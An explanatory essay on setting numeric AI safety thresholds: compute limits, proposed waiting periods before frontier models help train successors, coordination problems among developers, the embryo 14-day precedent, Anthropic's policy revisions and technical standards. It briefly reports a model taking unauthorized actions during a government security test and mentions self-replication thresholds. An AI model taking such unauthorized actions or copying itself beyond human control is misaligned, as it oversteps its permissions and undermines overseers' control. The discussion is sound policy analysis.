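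In 2023, the EU and American thresholds were both defensible because they served slightly different purposes. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then the strongest model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold would let a government regulate models like GPT-4, while the higher American one would let it watch for their successors. The compute used for the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year, so the tenfold difference between the thresholds amounted to about 18 months of growth.

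The difference in duties does not explain the gap as well. By the earlier formula, heavier duties should come with a higher threshold, but the EU has heavier duties and a lower threshold. A better defence of the EU's number is that developers of harmless models can ask for an exemption, which reduces the burden of a false alarm. California could make a similar argument for a lower threshold, since its revenue test already spares small companies from the heaviest duties.

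Evidence could still rule out either number. If models between 10^25 and 10^26 gave novices significant help with weapons, the higher threshold would be hard to defend because it leaves them all out. If the Commission spent most of its time on models in that interval and cleared nearly all of them, the EU's lower threshold would look wasteful.

Both numbers are also becoming outdated. In 2024, researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. That is a factor of about 23 over three years, so a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using roughly 4 × 10^23. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability should have fallen by that factor, while one meant to catch only the leading models should have risen, because those models now use far more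 compute. Neither government has changed its number, although either purpose would now justify a change larger than the gap between the two numbers.

One way around this is to define the threshold relative to the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Kumar and Manning found that a compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a relative threshold can stop covering models that are still dangerous. If the best model of 2026 can help a novice make a weapon, an equally capable model in 2028 can too, even if it is two years behind the state of the art by then.

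### A waiting period of 14, 60 or 90 days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a threshold measured in days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a law under which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier.

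Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his reason for the shorter period of 14 days: even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. That is a reason to wait, but it supports 7 or 30 days as well as 14. The D.C. Circuit made the same complaint about the EPA's reasons for 0.08.

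Researchers have estimated how much time each waiting period would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), also use the group's latest model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's.

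| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

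The delays to the two later milestones, white-collar automation and superintelligence, are longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. All the delays are fairly short because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would take 40 days with the new one, so each wait delays it by only 20 days, or 120 days over six generations.

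Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait. He assumes six generations remain before AI is beyond anyone's control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic and still finds the result hopelessly inadequate. If research continues during the waits at the rate in the previous example, the six waits gain only 28 days.

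Whether these delays are long enough depends on their purpose. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of roughly 174 days, and probably longer, since the gain per day was lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day wait. Every proposed length therefore fails the purpose condition if the wait is the only means of gaining a year.

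Amodei can reply that, besides the waiting period, he proposes outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. That delay adds little by itself. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

A waiting period can also give a developer time to find faults before it relies on a model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a wait that starts at 10 days and may rise to 90. The wait would increase because more capable models have problems that short tests can miss, such as faults that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. Evidence about how long testing takes can be a reason to reject particular lengths for this purpose.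 OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities to believing that it had them. If tests of a model's ability to do AI research take as long, 14 days is too short. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60, though it covered a whole company rather than a single model.

The case against a long wait is mostly about competition. Amodei estimates, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind rivals that didn't. If a law made every American company wait, they would keep their relative positions, and the lead over China would become the main constraint. A five-month delay would use up most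 of a six-month lead. Evidence that the lead was only four months would therefore count against a 90-day wait for anyone who thinks keeping the lead is essential.

This could explain why Anthropic asks Congress for a longer wait than it adopts itself. Its models are equally dangerous in both cases, but waiting has different consequences. Häggström rejects the distinction because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever competitors do. His objection is hard to answer if Anthropic's own work is the main danger, but weaker if a less careful company would take Anthropic's place.

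### Critics who find every proposed value too lax

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants them longer. He thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is too short for that without an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, which annawang cites, would allow only AIs at least nine months old to help with AI research. That is three times the longest waiting period Amodei suggests as a starting point.

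Others agree that the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the waiting periods "too fast" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which would make the length of any wait before it irrelevant.

These critics can be right even if the range claim is true, because every proposed value may fall outside the defensible range. Sixty days seems moderate compared with 14 and 90 days, but much less so compared with nine months. Being in the middle of the proposals doesn't make a value defensible, particularly when most of the proposals came from the companies that would have to wait.

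Much of this dispute is about facts. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, while Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right about the timing, the evidence condition excludes 14, 60 and 90 days as the main protection. At most one of Amodei and Lifland can be right about the time needed, so part of today's apparent range of defensible thresholds may come from ignorance.

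Some critics object to the kind of threshold, not just its value. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. If they are right, a capability threshold fails the evidence condition at every value. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than danger, though the cap would still need a number.

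### Disputes about the edges of the range

People who can't agree on the right value may not agree on the limits of the defensible range either. Someone who says that any threshold from 1.5 to 3 times the normal rate of progress is defensible has two disputed numbers to justify instead of one. Explaining why 1.49 is indefensible is as hard as explaining why 2 is better than 2.1.

A threshold can often be judged indefensible without knowing exactly where the defensible range ends. For example, 50 times the normal rate is too lax whether the upper limit is 3 or 6 times that rate. The limits may also be gradual, as Broome's view of permissibility suggests, with stronger objections to values further from the clearly defensible ones.

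People who disagree about the limits of the defensible range can still agree on a threshold. Suppose one regulator accepts any value from 1.5 to 3 and another accepts any value from 1.2 to 2.2. Both can accept a threshold of 2. If each insisted on a single best value, say 2.2 and 1.6, at least one would have to adopt a number it thought was wrong.

This doesn't help when the ranges don't overlap, as may be true of Anthropic and its strongest critics, or when a proposal is close to a disputed limit. Deciding whether a threshold of 3.2 is inside the range, for example, is no easier than finding the best value. The objection is therefore right about borderline proposals, but it gives no reason to doubt that a threshold of 50 is outside the range.

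### Cover for the laxest value

The range claim could also help a company that wants weak rules. If every value from 1.5 to 3 is defensible, the company can choose 3 and tell its critics that no other value has better support. Westover and Sheffield warn of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerous work and gain a stamp of approval.

A company can also use the claim that there is one correct value to excuse a lax threshold, by insisting that its threshold is correct or that it can't act until research has found the correct one. But the excuse is easier to make if a range of values is defensible, because the company then doesn't have to show that its threshold is better than a stricter one.

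Whether a threshold is defensible depends partly on what the company measures, which baseline it uses and how much proof it requires. Suppose each of these three choices, and the threshold itself, has a lax option that doubles the risk the company accepts compared with the middle option. Each lax option may be defensible alone, but a company that chose all four would accept 16 times the risk, which a critic would miss by checking them one at a time.

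The company's record across several thresholds is also informative. If it chose values without regard to its own interests, the chance that all five would fall in the laxest quarter of their defensible ranges would be about one in a thousand. A sincerely permissive view of risk might produce the same pattern, but a company that holds this view should be able to explain it and apply it even when doing so costs it money.

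A company's conduct outside its safety policy can also show whether it would accept a rule that did not favour it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but wants to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Outsiders need such evidence because they can't rely on a company's own account of its models. Mowshowitz doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

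## Why fix one exact value when several would do

If every threshold from 1.5 to 3 times the normal rate of progress is defensible, a developer that picks 2 seems to have chosen arbitrarily. Critics can ask why progress at 2.01 times the normal rate triggers new safeguards when 1.99 times does not. The developer can't cite a difference in danger, because there is hardly any.

There can be good reasons to set a line even when there is no reason to prefer one exact number. British taxpayers, for example, must file their online returns by 31 January. The government needs a deadline to plan, and people need time to collect their papers. Those reasons rule out the day after the tax year ends and a date ten years later, but they do not favour 31 January over 30 January. Someone fined for filing on 1 February can't fairly complain that the date was arbitrary, because every other date would be open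 to the same complaint.

A threshold of 2 can be defended in the same way. Choosing 50, or a new number for each model, would be arbitrary in a worse way.

### Aquinas and Finnis on making a general rule specific

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas explained how a law can be reasonable without being the only reasonable one. In New Advent's *Question 95. Human law*, a translation of part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he describes two ways to derive laws from moral principles. Some laws follow as conclusions, as "do not kill" follows from "do no harm". Others come from making a principle specific (*determinatio*), as a builder has to give a house some particular shape. For example, Aquinas thought morality requires punishing wrongdoers but leaves the kind of punishment to the lawmaker. A single law can involve both methods. Thomistica's *Natural Law or Conventional Arbitrariness*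 gives the example of a law that bans homicide, a conclusion, and sets a maximum sentence of 30 years, a *determinatio*.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, the legal philosopher John Finnis compares the lawmaker to an architect designing a maternity hospital. The commission requires doors more than two feet high, and every feature has some connection to the hospital's purpose, but almost every detail could have been different. Finnis accepts that such choices are partly arbitrary and considers this harmless.

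He also explains why people should obey a rule that could have been different. Suppose people ought to be protected from dangerous driving, and the responsible authority sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour for that purpose. Drivers then have a duty to stay below 30, although a limit of 32 would have given them a slightly different duty. The duty is only presumptive, because a seriously unjust rule loses its moral force.

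A legislature could reason in the same way, starting from the need to protect people against AI-assisted weapons and settling on a limit of 20 percentage points for the help a model gives to novices. A company that writes the same limit into its own policy has no comparable authority over anyone else, so the limit is binding only as a promise, if at all.

Finnis takes a similar view of court cases. He argues that judges must often be content to show that two or three interpretations are not wrong, while countless others are. He is replying to Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, who held that even very hard cases have one right answer.

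The hospital example doesn't prove that claim, because one design might still serve patients best even if no architect could identify it. But nobody can build the hospital until the architect chooses a design. So the case for fixing an exact number is equally good whether the best value is unknown or doesn't exist.

### When a convention can settle a moral question

In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) argues that people can sometimes create a right answer where there was none. A noisy party is clearly acceptable at 8 p.m. and clearly unacceptable at 3 a.m., but there is no exact moment when it becomes wrong. At 11.30 p.m. there may be no fact about whether the host is wronging the neighbours.

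If the residents all agree that parties may go on until midnight and no later, they give up their claims against noise before midnight and take on a duty to be quiet afterwards. Dougherty thinks they can do the same without a meeting. One host happens to stop at midnight, others copy her, and eventually everyone accepts midnight as the way things are done. The argument depends on this acceptance, because the custom doesn't change anyone's claims or duties if the neighbours merely put up with the noise and resent it.

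Dougherty also explains that people are more comfortable with a coin toss than with someone's arbitrary choice because everyone can see that the coin is unbiased, whereas a person may be favouring herself without knowing it. A developer that regards all values from 1.5 to 3 as equally good could remove this suspicion by letting its critics choose the value. If it refuses because 1.5 would be too burdensome, it does not think the values are equally good, and it should explain how it weighed the burden.

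A convention can fail to settle a moral question because it is unjust or because a minority rejects it. The minority's rejection matters less if they accept majority rule, or if they stayed silent when objecting would have been easy. What people can permit by agreement is also limited, since they can give up only their own claims.

On Dougherty's account, an agreement among AI developers can make their own obligations stricter, but it can't by itself make a risk to other people acceptable. If the leading developers agree on a threshold of 2, they can bind themselves to act when they reach it, but they can't waive the claims of people outside the industry who are exposed to the risk below 2.

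### Rivals who need the same line

Some conventions depend less on consent than others. It matters more that drivers all use the same side of the road than which side they use. Developers may likewise need a common threshold more than any particular one.

Suppose North and South, the hypothetical developers from earlier, now measure the same quantity. With a common threshold, they can share tests and auditors, and customers can compare their results. North is more cautious and prefers a threshold of 2, while South prefers 3. The table shows invented payoffs, with North's first in each cell.

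| | South sets 2 | South sets 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **North sets 2** | 10, 8 | 4, 4 |
| **North sets 3** | 4, 4 | 8, 10 |

If South sets 3, North gets 8 by also setting 3 and only 4 by setting 2. If South sets 2, North has even more reason to match it. The same is true for South. Once both have the same threshold, neither gains by changing it alone, so the agreement needs no enforcement. An agreement on "somewhere from 2 to 3" would be much less useful, because one could set 2 and the other 3, and each would get only 4.

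Coordination is a reason to fix an exact value even if nobody thinks it is the best one. But it is not evidence that the value is defensible. Two developers could coordinate just as successfully on 50, because the payoffs leave out the effects on everyone else.

The argument also assumes that neither developer gains by being laxer than the other. Suppose they agree to stop and add safeguards at 2, but one quietly waits until 3. That developer can keep training while its rival stops, and it then wins customers from the rival.

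| | South keeps to 2 | South waits until 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps to 2** | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| **North waits until 3** | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

North now does better by waiting whatever South does, getting 13 instead of 10 if South complies and 5 instead of 2 if it doesn't. The same is true for South. So both developers wait and get 5 each, even though they agree completely on the threshold and would each get 10 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

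OpenAI describes a problem of this kind from September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It reports "a real competitive cost" and wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. The second table shows that a shared number would not be enough.

Cheating gains a developer 3 in either column, so if auditors catch half of all cheating, a penalty of more than 6 makes complying the better choice. Repeated rounds can also encourage compliance. Suppose each developer complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then never complies again. A developer that cheats gets 13 once and 5 in every later round, while one that complies keeps getting 10. Complying is then at least as good if the chance of another round is 3 in 8 or more. A developer that expects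 the next training run to decide the whole contest would put the chance of another round below that, and would cheat.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes both points less formally. It compares voluntary agreements between companies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies could gradually reduce the risks they take. But it calls such agreements very fragile, because any leading company could defect and restart the race. Its own proposals mostly assume government enforcement, with auditors given extensive access inside the companies.

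Exact numbers make the auditors' job easier. One of the group's proposals would require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers and perhaps 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. The group offers these figures as examples, and would start the safety requirement at about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules were producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities. The group thinks a cap on total risk would be better in principle, but harder to enforce fairly because it depends on an assessor's judgement. Others would also be more likely to notice if an official took a bribe to ignore a breach of a compute rule than a breach of a risk cap.

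### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984, a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock answered a hard moral question with an exact number. It recommended that scientists be allowed to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for no more than 14 days after fertilisation.

The committee had a biological reason for a limit near that point. The primitive streak, a thickened band of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about 14 or 15 days. An embryo can split into identical twins until about then, so some people think no individual human being exists before that. But expert bodies had recommended different limits to the committee. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has finished embedding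 itself in the womb.

The report acknowledged that embryos develop continuously and that there is no biological reason to choose one stage as the limit. But the committee thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". If the rule had allowed research only on "early" embryos, neither scientists nor the public would have been sure what was legal. Warnock later explained that the exact number mattered less than having one, and that days are easy to count. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

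Dougherty's argument applies to only half of this case. He uses the developing embryo as his example of a moral question that people can't settle by waiving their own claims. If an embryo is a borderline case of a person, a society can bind itself to stop at 14 days, but it can't make earlier research permissible merely by agreeing to it. Three members of Warnock's committee rejected all research on embryos, so no choice of day could have satisfied them.

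For decades the 14-day limit on embryo research barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Some people soon called for extending the limit. Warnock argued in 2017 for keeping it unchanged, on the grounds that only a fixed limit can prevent a slippery slope.

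The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence scientists in many countries, removed embryo research past 14 days from its list of prohibited work in 2021. It called for public discussion and, where the law allowed such research, special review of each project, but it did not set a new limit. In November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, backed an extension to 28 days, which would require a change in the law. Supporters of 28 days argue that research on the third and fourth weeks could explain some miscarriages and birth defects. From about four weeks, scientists can study tissue donated after abortions, so there is less to gain from a later limit.

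People proposed moving the limit just as scientists were about to reach it. That timing is suspicious, but they had little reason to propose it earlier, when the limit was not yet preventing any research. Under the cost formula, a threshold should move when respecting it means giving up more. Honest and self-serving reasons for revising a threshold therefore tend to arise at the same time, and we cannot tell them apart by timing alone.

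### Committing in advance and keeping the freedom to revise

Aquinas, following Aristotle, argues for setting rules beforehand because lawmakers consider future cases in general terms, while judges decide about people in front of them and can be swayed by love, hatred or greed. A company that sets a threshold two years before reaching it is closer to the lawmaker's position. Once it has an expensive model ready for release, it is more like a judge deciding its own case.

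Commitments also affect how people behave before anyone reaches the threshold. Anthropic says it developed better filters against requests for help with weapons because it needed them to comply with its policy. Employees, rivals and governments can also plan around a commitment, but only if they expect the company to keep it.

The case for revising thresholds is that early ones are often wrong. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had specified, did not need such safeguards, and made them a trigger for further testing instead. The same revision extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, but it also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

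The value of being free to revise a threshold depends on how a company uses that freedom. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that new evidence will justify a change worth $100 million. If the company is free to revise, there is also a 10 per cent chance that it will loosen the threshold without good reason, at a cost of $400 million. The expected gain from this freedom is $30 million and the expected loss is $40 million, so a binding commitment is better. If outside review halves the chance of an unjustified change, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the freedom to revise is better than a binding commitment.

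### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic gave up its best-known commitment in February 2026. Its original system of safety levels, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced an earlier promise with ones that depend on the company's competitors. They cover highly capable models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant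 lead. The company will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments that Anthropic can't yet match.

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

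The announcement added three more reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected. Quick tests could no longer settle whether the risk from biological weapons was low or high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly and were giving priority to growth and competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

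Anthropic is refusing to be the developer in the second payoff table that complies alone and gets a payoff of 2. Its new promises resemble the strategy of cooperating only with those who cooperate, which can work in a repeated game.

However, the promises don't cover the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. If American companies are as close as Amodei estimates, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

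Enterprise AI World concludes that the change leaves Anthropic "far less constrained by its own safety policies". Critics can add that a promise to pause matters most when a company would lose a lot by pausing, which a company with a long lead would not. Every competitor could also give Anthropic's reason for continuing. If they all did, each would wait for the others to become careful, which is the outcome worth 5 to each developer in the table.

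Anthropic can reply that it was open about what it was doing. It could have kept the pledge in name by defining the safeguards for higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit. The idea that competition might justify an exception also predates 2026. METR's 2023 outline of such policies allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' work was dangerous enough, provided it stated openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy keeps part of this condition by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If the company relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve.

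Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic has since paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. So a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders couldn't have counted on this pause in advance. Pausing for a few weeks after an incident is also a smaller step than waiting until safeguards are adequate.

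### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A clearer case of a convenient change came a year earlier. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. The narrower standard may have been sensible, since it is very hard for a company to protect against its own engineers. But Anthropic could have given that reason long before it needed the change.

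Anthropic has since promised, in its 2026 policy, to "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. This is a useful test. Difficulty by itself is a bad reason to revise a goal, while new evidence about the danger, or about what a safeguard would accomplish, is a good one. The February change had mixed support by this test. One reason for it was that the later safeguards were too hard to achieve alone, which is a bad reason. Another was that pausing alone would not make the world safer. That is a good reason if true, but Anthropic could have considered it in 2023, when it made the pledge.

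The test for future goals is also weaker than it looks because Anthropic applies it itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times in the 29 months to February 2026, and four more times in the next five. Frequent revision makes each threshold harder to rely on, though it may also mean the company is learning quickly.

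By contrast, the British researchers who stopped at 13 days could not rewrite the 14-day rule themselves, and had to obey it while they tried to persuade Parliament to change it. A company could impose a similar delay on itself whenever it loosens a threshold, for example by applying the change only to models whose training begins at least six months later. It would then have to decide before it knew which model would benefit. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately, since few people suspect a company of tightening its rules for its own convenience.

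A company that rewords a threshold could also report results under both the old and new wording for a while. If Anthropic reported when it would have met the April 2026 version of its AI research threshold, outsiders could see whether the July rewording delayed its November announcement.

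## What technical standards can settle

Anthropic could reword its AI research threshold because it had written the definitions itself. A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), agrees and publishes. It would give every developer the same definitions, so no company could change the meaning of "twice the normal rate" on its own. Shared definitions would resolve many disputes about thresholds but would help much less with disputes about how much risk to accept, though a standard can make those look settled too.

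### Terms, tests and margins for error

Two developers could both promise to add safeguards once a model solves 70 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. One might give the model a single attempt at each task, while the other allows ten and counts the task as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score about 20 per cent on the first developer's test and 89 per cent on the second's. A standards committee could fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the details developers must report. It would need to know how real attackers work, for instance that they can usually try again after a failure, but it would not need a view on how much hacking society should tolerate.

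Definitions also need expert attention. Ziosi and colleagues point out that two ISO documents define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, a delayed product launch is a risk, and a developer could truthfully report that its overall risk had fallen because its finances had improved. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for frontier AI. They also note that most existing standards for AI risk were written for narrow systems, so a committee could not simply reuse them.

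Margins for error are partly a technical matter. Statisticians can establish how much repeated runs of the hacking test differ, say by up to three points either way, but someone still has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts, measurement error counts against whoever makes the claim. By that rule, a developer claiming its model was below 70 would need a score under 67, and a regulator claiming it was above 70 would need a score over 73. Between 67 and 73, neither could prove its claim, so the outcome would depend on who bore the burden of proof. By Rudner's argument, statisticians cannot assign that burden on the evidence alone.

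### Tolerable risk in two existing standards

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, publish guidance for committees that write safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

This definition makes tolerable risk depend on what people accept. Engineers have no special knowledge of what people accept, and a survey might be a better way to find out. The definition also doesn't specify which society counts, which is a serious difficulty for an AI model that people use worldwide. And a society can accept too much, just as American doctors in 1961 accepted hiding cancer diagnoses from patients.

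Guide 51 lists other ways to determine tolerable risk. A committee can look for the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, or consider what the product has to do and whether a measure is cost-effective. These approaches can give different answers. If people are used to a lawnmower that injures one user in 10,000 a year, a committee that goes by current values may favour leaving it alone, while one that weighs costs and benefits may favour adding a cheap guard that halves the injuries. The guide does not rank the approaches, but it calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

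Committees often have to choose a level of risk anyway. Under Guide 51, a committee may assess specific, known hazards itself, and it should then specify measures that reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A committee that writes a standard for cots, for example, has to state the widest gap allowed between the bars. It can do this without much controversy because infants vary little in size, so measurements rule out nearly every bad value. The committee can avoid most of the others by choosing a narrower gap, which costs almost nothing. AI thresholds lack both advantages, because risk probably rises gradually with capability and strict limits can be expensive.

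ISO took a different approach to medical devices. Its risk management standard, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels" (ISO, 2019). Clause 4.2 requires the manufacturer's top management to define a policy for these criteria (quoted in Outsourced Pharma, 2020). The policy must ensure that the criteria reflect regulations, international standards, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns.

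The introduction to the American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), explains that the subject is hard because doctors, patients, manufacturers and governments can each place a different value on the same risk and benefit. Their perceptions depend on culture, education and the patient's state of health. The manufacturer is only "one of the stakeholders", but it is the one that judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

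Two companies could follow ISO 14971 correctly and reach different decisions about equally safe insulin pumps. If each pump has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a fatal fault, a company whose policy accepts anything below 1 in 50,000 can sell its pump, while a company that accepts nothing above 1 in a million has to improve its own. A regulator might still reject the first company's limit, because the policy has to follow national rules. An auditor can check objectively whether a pump meets a company's criteria, but that does not make the choice of criteria objective.

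A similar standard for AI would let one developer set its threshold at 1.5 times the normal rate of progress and another at 3 times. It would still be useful because each developer would have to write down its criteria in advance and test its models against them. Outsiders could then find cases where a developer had broken its own rule or used a much laxer rule for biology than for hacking.

### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

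The European Union's AI Act makes this gap a legal problem. Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. The supplier must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. Guide 51 has nearly the same order of priority. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

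The phrase does not specify who judges. Because the duty falls on the supplier, the supplier judges first, and for most kinds of high-risk system no outside body has to approve that judgement before the product goes on sale. Authorities can investigate later, but the Act contains no figure they could compare with the supplier's.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, could fill this gap. Under Article 40, once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Suppliers don't have to use the standard, but those that use it have much less to prove. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, following the standards also lets the supplier do its own assessment instead of using an outside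 assessor.

In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they decided to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first vote could skip the second. In the same month, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public consultation. Even after the two bodies publish a standard, the legal presumption has to wait for the Commission to act.

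A hiring system might wrongly reject 4 per cent of qualified men and 6 per cent of qualified women. A standard can define a wrongful rejection, require separate results for each group, and specify how many people to test. The supplier needs about 1,900 qualified applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a conventional statistical test. None of this determines whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable.

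The committee then has two main options. It can write a maximum gap into the standard, which gives its judgement much of the force of law. Or it can copy ISO 14971 and tell each supplier to set a maximum, but then the legal presumption may protect whatever maximum the supplier chose.

### Whether standards bodies have a mandate

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that if standards bodies answer hard ethical questions themselves, their answers lack democratic legitimacy, because technical discussions tend to exclude the public and people without specialist knowledge. They also object to writing down an existing consensus instead, as the major standards body they studied had usually done, because the consensus may be wrong or may not exist. Developers and users then have to make the difficult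 decisions, while everyone else gets a false sense of safety.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino reach a related conclusion in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). An early draft of the Act required suppliers to reduce risk "as far as possible", which they found unworkable. They prefer a test of reasonableness that weighs costs and benefits and is open about the value judgements involved. To give those judgements what they call civic legitimacy, they want regulators to provide detailed guidance or take part, and people affected by the systems to have a real say.

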